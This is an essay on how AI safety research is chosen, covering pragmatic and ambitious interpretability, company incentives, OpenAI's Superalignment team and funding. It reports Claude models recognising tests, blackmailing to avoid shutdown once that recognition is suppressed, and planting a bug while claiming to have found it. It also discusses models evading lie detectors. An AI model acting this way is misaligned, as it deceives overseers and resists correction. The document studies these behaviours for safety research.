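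Other problems seemed likely to get worse. When a researcher disables one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. Newer models also write long chains of thought and use software tools, which makes the process much more complicated than a single prediction. The team suspects that networks contain some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure but very little on the rest.

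This is good evidence that reconstruction scores were a bad guide to progress. It is weaker evidence against complete reverse-engineering, because the team tested one family of tools and says it made "significant tactical errors" in how it measured them. The team still regards ambitious work as one bet among several. It advises the next researcher to do something else, but that advice depends partly on how many people are already trying to reverse-engineer networks, which the team admits is hard to estimate.

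### Proxy tasks and the two-week limit

The team's new procedure is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. A focused project has four steps:

1. Decide how the work could reduce risk. For example, people will need to test whether future models are aligned.
2. Choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them.
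3. Find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, researchers could take a current model that behaves differently under test and try to suppress the difference.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if these fail.

A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to their research goal. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Google DeepMind admires this study but sees a flaw in the teams' access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, which let them partly solve the task with a clever search.

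In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, then look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. It advises anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task to set another deadline and to extend only once.

For example, two researchers supervised by the team studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the original model it was trained from, and found that the biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The original model could continue quite well from "Wait", so perhaps it could already reconsider an answer but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment they had not planned when they started. They had the original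 model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Whether a two-week limit helps depends on how quickly good research directions show promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one direction in 20 is worth pursuing and that three months of work always reveals which. A researcher who spends three months on each direction can try four a year and will find an average of 0.2 good ones. With two weeks on each, the researcher can try 26 a year, and will find an average of 0.65 good ones if half of the good directions show promise that quickly, but only 0.13 if a tenth do. The short limit is better if more than about 15% of good directions show promise within two weeks. Fundamental work may well fall below that threshold. The team accepts that its approach might sacrifice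 some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much pure curiosity the field needs.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its alignment tests

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of recognising tests. The model sometimes wrote to the researchers that it had noticed a test, and in one case that Fortune (2025) reported, it added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. This could have meant that Anthropic had solved alignment, or that the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

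Researchers led by Jack Lindsey separated these possibilities by changing the model's internal activity. Their method, called steering, can be very simple. They give the model two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the scenario is fictional or real, and record the activity each produces. The difference between the two recordings is a direction v that roughly represents "this is a test". They then run the real evaluation and replace the activity h at each step with

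h − αv

where α controls the strength of the change. With v partly removed, the model was less likely to treat the scenario as a test, and it misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%. A direction from a single pair of prompts worked better than anything the researchers got from sparse autoencoders.

Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers still used the autoencoders to find features related to evaluations, and saw these features become active more often as training went on. The autoencoders therefore helped reveal the problem, but a simpler method was better at suppressing it, which fits the team's view of what sparse autoencoders are good for.

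The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's technical report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, concludes that recognising tests influenced some of the model's alignment-relevant behaviour. But whenever the researchers suppressed this recognition, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better. Misbehaviour rose only in some cases, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also notes. The features Anthropic identified explained only a small part of why the model misbehaved in some runs and not others.

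Anthropic did not know how the effect worked. The model may not have been deceiving anyone strategically, because recognising a test might simply have reminded it of its ethical principles. Besides "this is a test", the direction might also have included concepts related to good behaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that would never have occurred naturally. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. Many directions stopped the model from mentioning the test without making it attempt blackmail, so the result depends on which direction the researchers chose. The experiment shows convincingly that 0% was too reassuring, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement figure.

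The project also didn't start the way the four-step procedure prescribes. Lindsey's team steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and found that the model resorted to blackmail more often. Lindsey told Google DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Another project he supervised had no clear goal for a month or two before it found something interesting. Google DeepMind thinks his team can work this way because it has excellent judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new model. Even so, Google DeepMind's best example supports using tasks to check discoveries more than it supports using them to choose projects.

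### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that, in his personal opinion, the goal should still be to fully understand how neural networks work.

Gao's first reason is that understanding makes problems much easier to diagnose. A programmer can look for a bug by having the program print messages as it runs, but each message gives only a little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would do the same for AI, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an aligned model and one pretending to be aligned may give identical answers.

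Like other supporters of principled methods, Gao expects understanding to carry over better to new systems. Developers who know why a method works can tell which changes would break it, or at least get some warning. He adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break eventually, and that the people who use them are just hoping they last long enough.

Google DeepMind's team had complained that ambitious work lacked good feedback. Gao disagrees and suggests two kinds of measurement. Researchers can explain when a feature becomes active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also identify a circuit, the set of components they think produces a behaviour, and test whether those components are necessary and sufficient. By the strictest measures available, every existing technique scores zero. Gao takes this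 to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve. It also creates a problem for researchers' careers, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

Gao's best evidence is a comparison with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how a small model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation left out another major type of component. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new circuits are at least 200 times smaller, and a person can often understand one fully in a day.

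The circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with its average value and see whether the model can still do the task. Older studies often averaged over examples of that task, so the averages could contain useful information about it. Gao's group averages over all the kinds of text that the model trained on, which removes most of this help.

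Gao acknowledges an important limitation of the comparison. His group found these circuits in new models, which it trained with far fewer connections than ordinary ones so that they would be easier to understand. He thinks the methods could probably work on existing models too, but this kind of training can't scale to the most capable ones. Even in the sparse models, neurons chosen at random are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model, on the scale of OpenAI's 2018 language model GPT-1, that could help researchers learn how to build a larger one.

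Google DeepMind's team is wary of starting with very small models because it thinks they are so different from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks. Gao accepts the need for measurement, and the team accepts making correct predictions about a model as a valid proxy task. They disagree mainly about whether researchers can learn enough about a large model by measuring a small one.

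### Can anyone fully understand a neural network?

One reader of Gao's post argued that full understanding is impossible because the world is very detailed and AI models absorb too much of that detail for anyone to hold in mind. The reader added that answering one question at a time would not avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model could invalidate it, which again requires knowing everything. The reader used to find it more plausible to seek strong evidence instead of certainty, but now thinks that self-repair and components that work against each other make this hard in practice. The reader also questioned whether settling for strong evidence should be called ambitious.

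The objection is strongest against certainty and weaker against the rest of Gao's case. A debugger helps a programmer who doesn't understand every line of the program, and circuits can become much simpler without ever covering a whole model. The same reader likes most of the ambitious research agendas and wants the field to keep them.

Another reader defended ambitious work by arguing that the alternatives are limited. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour, such as the output of a lie detector, and try to reduce it. A model trained to avoid setting off the detector can learn to be honest, but it can also learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Developers can slow this down by using the detector only to choose between training methods, not in training itself, though they are still selecting for models that pass the test. A third reader thought even this understated the problem,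 because an advanced AI might encrypt its thoughts.

The defender argued that ambitious interpretability should have more potential because people who know why a signal went wrong can fix the cause. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a model can't learn to evade a more detailed explanation too. The defender also called an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, possibly with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years could agree that ambitious work has more potential and still choose pragmatic work.

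*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related worry that a team trying to understand a model and improve a score at the same time will end up caring only about the score. One of its examples is a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. The tool can invent thoughts the model never had, and researchers can't trace which part of the activity led to the description. The risk is real, although Google DeepMind's team at least tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from what they care about.

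### ARC's challenge of 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a direct test of how far ambitious interpretability had come. It is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most language models have billions. ARC had most closely studied the family of networks whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

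| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC applies the strict standard from its work on random networks. Researchers must calculate the result, in this case the network's accuracy, from the network's structure alone. For the smallest network, they divided the possible inputs into six regions, worked out what the network does in each, and calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate.

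ARC also checks whether an explanation leaves too much to luck. Each yes-or-no fact about the network that researchers have to look up because they could not deduce it counts as one bit. The explanation of the smallest network used about 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to find the network's parameters. If so, the explanation accounts for everything training achieved. A list of every region in a much deeper network would fail this test, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

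The researchers found meaningful parts in the network with 432 parameters. One of its 16 neurons approximately tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another measures how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, so it is active only when the latest number is a new maximum. They explained five neurons in this way, and used the same idea to hand-build a network that was 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and small errors in the explanation add up. The researchers could not calculate the original network's accuracy as efficiently as they could estimate it by running examples. ARC has challenged others to find a method of calculating it that is as efficient.

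Under a looser standard, the five neurons might have counted as a success. Gao's circuits are much easier to understand than ARC's networks, but his group trained its models to be simple, whereas ARC's learnt in the ordinary way. *AlgZoo* suggests that fully reverse-engineering a commercial model is very far off, because language models can easily do these tasks and so must contain something at least as complicated. It doesn't show that the goal is impossible. ARC thinks the field has spent too little time trying to fully understand slightly complicated models, and it regards this kind of analysis as preparation for methods that a computer could apply automatically.

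### Anthropic's partial view of a large model

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they had found a small but important part of the internal activity of Claude models. The idea of a global workspace comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

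Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer. The derivative measures how much a small change at one layer affects the end result. They average it over 1,000 texts, so that J reflects what a pattern of activity usually leads the model to say and not its effect in one particular context. To read the model's state, they multiply its current activity by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns the result into a ranked list of words.

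These words often reveal something missing from the model's answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared on the list before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and claim to have discovered it. "Panic" and "fake" appeared on the list before the model had written anything similar.

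The patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they matter a lot for reasoning. Anthropic says that when its researchers stopped Claude from using them, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced abilities.

The researchers also returned to Sonnet 4.5's habit of recognising tests. They placed the model in a scenario where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, and removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and in 13 of 180 (7%) after it. This is close to the earlier figure of 8%, but the two figures measure different things, since this one comes from six versions of a single scenario. The result still supports the earlier conclusion,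 using a different method. In most runs the model still refused, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong.

Each side can cite part of this work as support. It began with a broad scientific question and led to a general claim about how large models reason, as supporters of ambitious research would hope. But the researchers succeeded without explaining most of the model, and they tested their ideas on practical problems. They still don't know what causes a concept to enter this part of the model's activity.

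They also do not claim that the tool is enough to catch a misaligned model. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, and it might never reveal a well-practised kind of misbehaviour. They did not test what happens if developers train a model against the tool's readings, so the concern about a ceiling applies here too.

### When partial understanding is enough

How much people need to understand about a model depends on what they want to do. Lindsey's team did not need to know how Sonnet 4.5 worked to show that a test result was misleading, and Gemini's confusion was visible in its own words. Guaranteeing that a model has no hidden plan is much harder, because the plan could be in a part nobody has explained. The Jacobian lens leaves at least 90% of the variation in activity unexplained, and ARC could not account for 11 of 16 neurons. Pragmatic work could therefore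 be the best choice for the next researcher even if it never provides such a guarantee. Ngo and Shah disagree partly about whether people will need one, and interpretability research has not settled the question.

No one has compared the two approaches fairly by giving similar teams the same problem and several years. Google DeepMind's researchers switched after gaining experience and as models became much more interesting to study, so their later success cannot all be due to the new procedure. The case is also a poor guide to some other ambitious fields. A failed attempt to understand a whole network can still produce a tool that reads part of it, as sparse autoencoders do, but a mathematical theory of agency might be useless until it is nearly complete.

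## Why does safety work inside AI companies tend towards small changes?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave scientific reasons for lowering its aims. But its members also work for a company that sells AI models, and critics think companies steer safety researchers towards small changes regardless of the science. They say that a company has an existing product to improve, that its managers reward work on current problems, and that its researchers can study models that outsiders can't. They also say safety staff may have too little influence to ask their colleagues for anything expensive.

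### The pull of existing products

By the time a safety researcher joins a frontier AI company, the company has already chosen how to build its models and is working on the next release. A researcher who improves the current training method may soon see the improvement in use, but one who thinks the company should build AI on entirely different principles has no product to try them in.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used incentives like these to predict what companies would work on. For each kind of safety research, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does well on all three, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult people or explain how to commit crimes. A related method called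 debate has two AIs criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. It might help people supervise AI that knows more than they do, but it was far from ready. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were nearly ready, because these would bring benefits sooner and more reliably.

They saw even less incentive for "safety by design", which tries to replace today's methods of building AI with fundamentally safer ones. This approach includes agent foundations and attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in certain ways. Such research probably won't improve current products, the public pays little attention to it, and governments can hardly require companies to make speculative discoveries.

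This explains why a company might prefer incremental work, but it doesn't show that release schedules change what researchers do. The closest thing to direct evidence is the report in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. At that rate, a team on a four-year project would have had to justify its share 16 times.

### Managers, model access and changing beliefs

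*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* was written by someone who was about to join a frontier company's safety team and had asked many people for their views. It warns that most employees, unless they are quite senior, should expect to speed up an existing research programme instead of starting their own. They would also struggle to pursue very risky or exploratory ideas. Teams compete for resources and for the chance to get their work into products, and researchers may feel pressure to produce results that fit the leadership's vision.

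A manager inside a company has to convince other people that the team's work will make an important future system safer. They are probably easier to convince if the work fixes a problem they have already seen. The argument is plausible, but the post has no data on pay or promotion, and its author had not yet started the job.

Access to frontier models could also narrow research. According to the post, companies mostly do research where they have an advantage because it needs the latest models, a lot of compute or specialised infrastructure. Highly theoretical work like ARC's happens elsewhere. The post also links to a harsher view from the safety researcher John Wentworth, who thinks company researchers work on the problems that are easiest to study and avoid the hard ones.

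But specialisation isn't necessarily a distortion. A mathematician who studies networks with random weights would gain little from seeing an unreleased model, so it makes sense for the company to hire someone else. The field has a problem only if companies attract so many of the best people that too few remain for other work. The post raises this concern because a whole generation of talented, motivated people seems to be going to the same places, working on the same problems and adopting similar views.

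Safety researchers' views may also change after they join a company. People tend to move towards the opinions of those they talk to every day, and the typical company employee may be less afraid of future AI than a new safety researcher. Employees may also own shares that gain value if the company succeeds. A researcher who joined to work on a fundamental problem could sincerely come to believe that small improvements will be enough.

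The post allows that the company's view may be more accurate, which makes a change of mind hard to interpret. Shah's team at Google DeepMind gave a technical reason for moving from conceptual research to work on current models. An outsider can assess that reason but can't tell how much the team's surroundings made it more persuasive.

### What company safety teams publish

If companies favour small changes, their publications should show it. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

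| Type of research | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% |
| Reliability on unusual inputs | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| AI control | 0% |
| Everything else | 11% |

The results partly fit the predictions. Human feedback came first, and safety by design produced only two papers. But interpretability came second, even though most customers would hardly notice progress in it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability results help companies recruit technical staff, or that the figure reflects Anthropic's values and history, since Anthropic wrote most of these papers. The interests of a company's founders and researchers can therefore make a large difference.

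The categories also don't measure ambition. Human feedback covers both debate and small refinements to chatbot training, and interpretability is just as mixed. The count leaves out work that companies don't publish. A method that makes models both safer and more useful is valuable to competitors, so the count may miss many of the small product improvements that critics have in mind. The pattern can change quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control, but Google DeepMind has since started working on it.

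*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, and compares five companies with six American universities. Company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

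This is some evidence against the idea that companies draw researchers towards the problems of their current products. The study's explanation is that companies have commercial reasons not to publicise the faults of products they are selling, and that many of their researchers believe the greatest danger will come from future autonomous models. The 4% figure comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, so it leaves out papers that use other words and problems that companies fixed without writing about them. Even so, it suggests that company researchers can neglect the everyday problems of AI and still do incremental work, since most tests of unreleased models are incremental too.

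*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a more informal count, used a language model to classify the titles of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to 2025. It measures how much of their research concerns safety. None of the three counts sorts papers by ambition, and none covers 2026. The claim that company safety work tends towards small changes therefore rests mainly on testimony and arguments about incentives.

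### Ten people on the inside

A lack of influence may limit safety staff more than their choice of research topic does. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, imagines a company rushing to develop AI. Its leaders occasionally talk about risk but don't take misalignment seriously, while ten of its employees do. The company lets staff start projects without much permission, so the ten can add their own safety measures. But they have to be careful to make it easier for the company to let them continue than to fire them.

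Their measures therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's compute. The measures also have to be easy for colleagues to comply with, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder. The ten can still build something as complicated as they like inside their own team.

Shlegeris considers this scenario "scarily plausible". A single careless company might lead the field, or several companies might have powerful AI at once and some of them might be careless. He thinks the ten could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, and that outsiders should help by developing methods that work on a small budget. People outside the company may therefore also have a reason to concentrate on such methods.

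The scenario is a thought experiment, and people with experience of companies disputed its details. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the compute figure, reasoned that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would get 1% of the compute if it were shared equally, and perhaps more because colleagues would easily see that some of their projects were reasonable. Rohin Shah also started at 1% but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%, because the ten wouldn't be on a team that normally needs much compute and the company would consider their work less useful than other people's.

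Shah didn't think the exact share mattered much, since 0.3% is enough for useful safety work. His main objection was that almost all useful work disrupts someone else's. Companies have complicated systems with many constraints, and even getting the necessary information means bothering someone. He thought checking the company's internal use of AI after the fact might be an exception, since it wouldn't hold anyone up. Another participant thought Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

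If Shah is right, staff with little influence can do even less than Shlegeris supposes. Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would accomplish much, and one commenter agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill. Other readers pointed out that the company might restrict information between teams, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. One suggested that the ten look for safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching users' attempts to bypass its safeguards. This would solve the problem of influence but draw the group towards improvements the company already wants.

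The scenario is mostly about putting safety measures into use rather than research. Ten employees could work on a theory of how networks generalise without disturbing anyone, but they would need their colleagues' cooperation to train large models or change how the company builds its products.

### How a safety budget works

A company's safety budget is the total amount of money, compute, time and usefulness it will give up for safety. Shlegeris sets out this idea in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, which assumes that a company chooses the measures that reduce risk most within its budget. People who want more safety can then either develop better techniques, so that the same budget reduces risk further, or use their influence to increase the budget.

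Suppose a company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company could adopt any of the four measures below. The numbers are invented, and the reductions in risk add up.

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small fix | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| Smaller fix | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Safeguard | 4% | 2.5 points |
| Redesign | 10% | 5 points |

If the company will give up only 2% of usefulness, it can adopt the two fixes, which leave a risk of 8.5%. A researcher could find a way to apply the safeguard that gives up only 1%. The company would then combine the safeguard with the better fix and lower the risk to 6.5%, while still giving up only 2%. Alternatively, staff could persuade the company to give up 6% of usefulness. It would then adopt both fixes and the original safeguard, and the risk would fall to 6%.

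Now suppose an ambitious project improves the redesign so that it removes 8 points of risk but still costs 10%. The project achieves nothing if the budget is 2% or 6%. If the budget is 10%, the project lowers the risk from 5% to 2%. Researchers who expect to have little influence therefore have good reason to avoid methods that will be expensive to use.

But a method that takes few resources to use need not come from incremental research. A fundamental discovery might take almost no resources to apply, while an incremental measure such as company-wide monitoring can be a considerable burden. The model favours results that take few resources to apply, and researchers may take that as a reason to prefer modest projects, because it is easier to predict what resources those will require.

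Shlegeris describes two situations in which the model works well. In one, the company shares the researcher's concerns but has to hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. In the other, the company cares less about the risk but will make concessions to people who care more. For instance, employees might threaten to quit, then choose the concessions they think will reduce risk most relative to the burden on the company.

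The model works badly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs. A company that wants to calm its staff will choose the least expensive measure that does so. Outside assessors have to concentrate on problems they can explain to their audience, and regulators have to choose in advance measures that they will be able to check. In these cases, whether a measure is adopted depends partly on who likes it and how easily others can verify it. A company could adopt something that looks good but achieves little, or public pressure could force it to accept an expensive measure that its own staff could never have obtained.

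Shlegeris has had second thoughts about how he used the model. He and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt spent much time looking at safety from the point of view of a company with little to spare. He considers this a healthy exercise, because company staff often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. But he worries that it biased him towards asking what people can do with little influence, rather than how to bring about major changes. He still thinks a few employees using techniques that need few resources may reduce the risk significantly, but he is less keen on this approach than when he wrote about the ten employees, and more interested in getting companies to make bigger sacrifices.

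### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised an ambitious safety project 20% of the compute it had secured so far, to be used over four years. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that aimed to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said this would need scientific and technical breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, would lead the team with Jan Leike, another researcher. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

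Leike later told the New Yorker that the project was also "a pretty effective retention tool". This resembles the negotiation in Shlegeris's model, because a company that needed safety-minded employees had a reason to offer them a bigger budget.

In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are. But half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised compute. Researchers could ask for extra computing power between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

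The New Yorker reported similar complaints in April 2026, in an article that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic.

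It is hard to say exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years, for example, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so the promised compute would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company provided 5% of the 2023 amount in a year when its total had grown fivefold, the team would get 1% of that year's total. OpenAI's announcement also said the compute was dedicated to the problem, without expressly reserving it for the team. OpenAI later said it was still upholding the commitment.

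Read generously, the promise therefore allows for a low share in the first year. The refusals are harder to explain, because the team was supposed to be the company's main effort to solve the problem and was asking for far less than a fifth of the company's compute.

Sutskever's loss of influence probably made the team's shortage of compute worse. In November 2023, he and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at OpenAI. Kahn's sources said that he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the problems grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Another said that the team had struggled for compute from the start, which would mean that even a co-founder's support had not been enough to secure it.

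Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its broader research. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August. They included Collin Burns, the lead author of the December paper.

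Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing in future safety work. They said that empirical understanding could guide the way forward. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

Superalignment is the clearest case of a company giving up an ambitious safety project, but it is imperfect evidence of how companies treat such projects. The team lasted about ten months of a planned four years, too short a time to show much about whether the research would have worked. It also lost its most powerful supporter in a struggle over who should run the company. The case does show how fragile an ambitious project can be when it depends on others continuing to give up something valuable.

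### A shorter path to deployment

An outside researcher with a useful result has to hope that someone at the right company reads it, considers it good enough to change current practice, and makes the change. A company researcher has managers whose job includes making the case for the team's work. This more direct route to adoption matters more to people who expect powerful AI soon, because outside research may take years to influence a company.

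A small improvement can also reach many people. Suppose a product handles a billion conversations and gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 100,000. A change that halves the rate prevents 5,000 such conversations. A much better method from a university group prevents none if no company adopts it. This calculation is less helpful for catastrophic risks, where the main question is whether the change works on the one system that turns out to be dangerous.

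Companies also offer strong colleagues, compute and models that outsiders may not see for months, which can help exploratory research as well as incremental research. In the discussion of *Reasons for and against*, one company researcher said that the infrastructure mainly allows bigger experiments, and that avoiding the company's software is often more productive. Another replied that the infrastructure also allows more small experiments, because frontier companies have so much compute per researcher. By comparison, when this person worked at Microsoft, some teams had the equivalent of roughly two graphics processors of a kind that students can rent.

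*Reasons for and against* also observes that most promising safety research programmes began outside AI companies, which adopted them once they looked promising. Its most recent example is AI control, which Redwood pioneered. If this is the usual pattern, companies' preference for small changes may not matter much, as long as other organisations can try the riskier ideas. But companies may also start ambitious work and abandon it without publishing, which this observation would miss.

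### Ambitious projects that companies support

The tendency towards small changes has clear exceptions. One company researcher reported "a shocking amount of research freedom" and said that a paper on scaling up sparse autoencoders would not have happened without it, but thought this experience was probably unrepresentative. A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's scenario made an exception for Anthropic, saying that many people there would try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice.

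More recent examples come from interpretability. Gao's group at OpenAI was still pursuing full understanding in late 2025, more than a year after Superalignment ended. Anthropic has also allowed exploratory work, such as its "global workspace" research.

Companies may find interpretability easier to support than other ambitious research. Delaney and colleagues thought it could attract technical recruits and help companies design more useful models. It also produces publishable results along the way and benefits from access to the company's own models. Agent foundations has few of these advantages, so the success of interpretability doesn't show that a company would support a large project on the mathematics of agency.

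The resources a project needs may matter as much as its subject. Gao's group works with small models, so it can pursue a very ambitious aim without asking other teams to delay a release or give up many chips. Superalignment needed so much compute that it had to compete with the company's other plans for it every quarter.

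## Do grants, universities and public institutes make ambitious work easier?

A researcher whose project is too ambitious for an AI company can apply for a grant, join a university or look for a public institute that will pay for it. Dan Braun doubts that this removes the pressure to aim lower. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a post online by the end of May 2026, he blamed both jobs and funding for the shortage of ambitious safety research, and thanked the people who had tried it anyway without receiving "riches and accolades". Commenters accepted his claim about jobs more readily than his claim about funding.

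### How much money goes to ambitious research?

One commenter agreed that companies push their staff towards whatever problems are currently important, but saw no similar bias among funders. The commenter was glad that ARC had pursued its theoretical work, but could not think of any ambitious direction the field should encourage more. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have done more useful work and because their grand aims made the research worse.

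A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, then said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurance of safety. The figure covered only people who were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the LessWrong literature well. Coefficient had made many of the grants in the last few months and had not yet paid all of them out. The grantmaker added that this was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another major funder, spends in a year. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts SFF's planned giving at $20–40 million.

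The estimate is good evidence that ambitious researchers can get grants, but weaker evidence about whether funders are biased, which depends on how they treat ambitious proposals compared with incremental ones of similar expected value. Nobody in the discussion gave Coefficient's total spending on technical safety for the same year, so the estimate's share of that total is unknown. For comparison, Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro (2025) announced a separate plan in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. Mathematical safety research is clearly more than a token part of the funder's work.

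The grantmaker's criteria also classify work by its method rather than its ambition. They would probably exclude Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI but could include a small extension of a known theorem. The grantmaker admitted that other definitions were possible and that the figure didn't establish how much funders discourage ambition, but thought it put a limit on how much they could. Coefficient wanted to spend more on such work.

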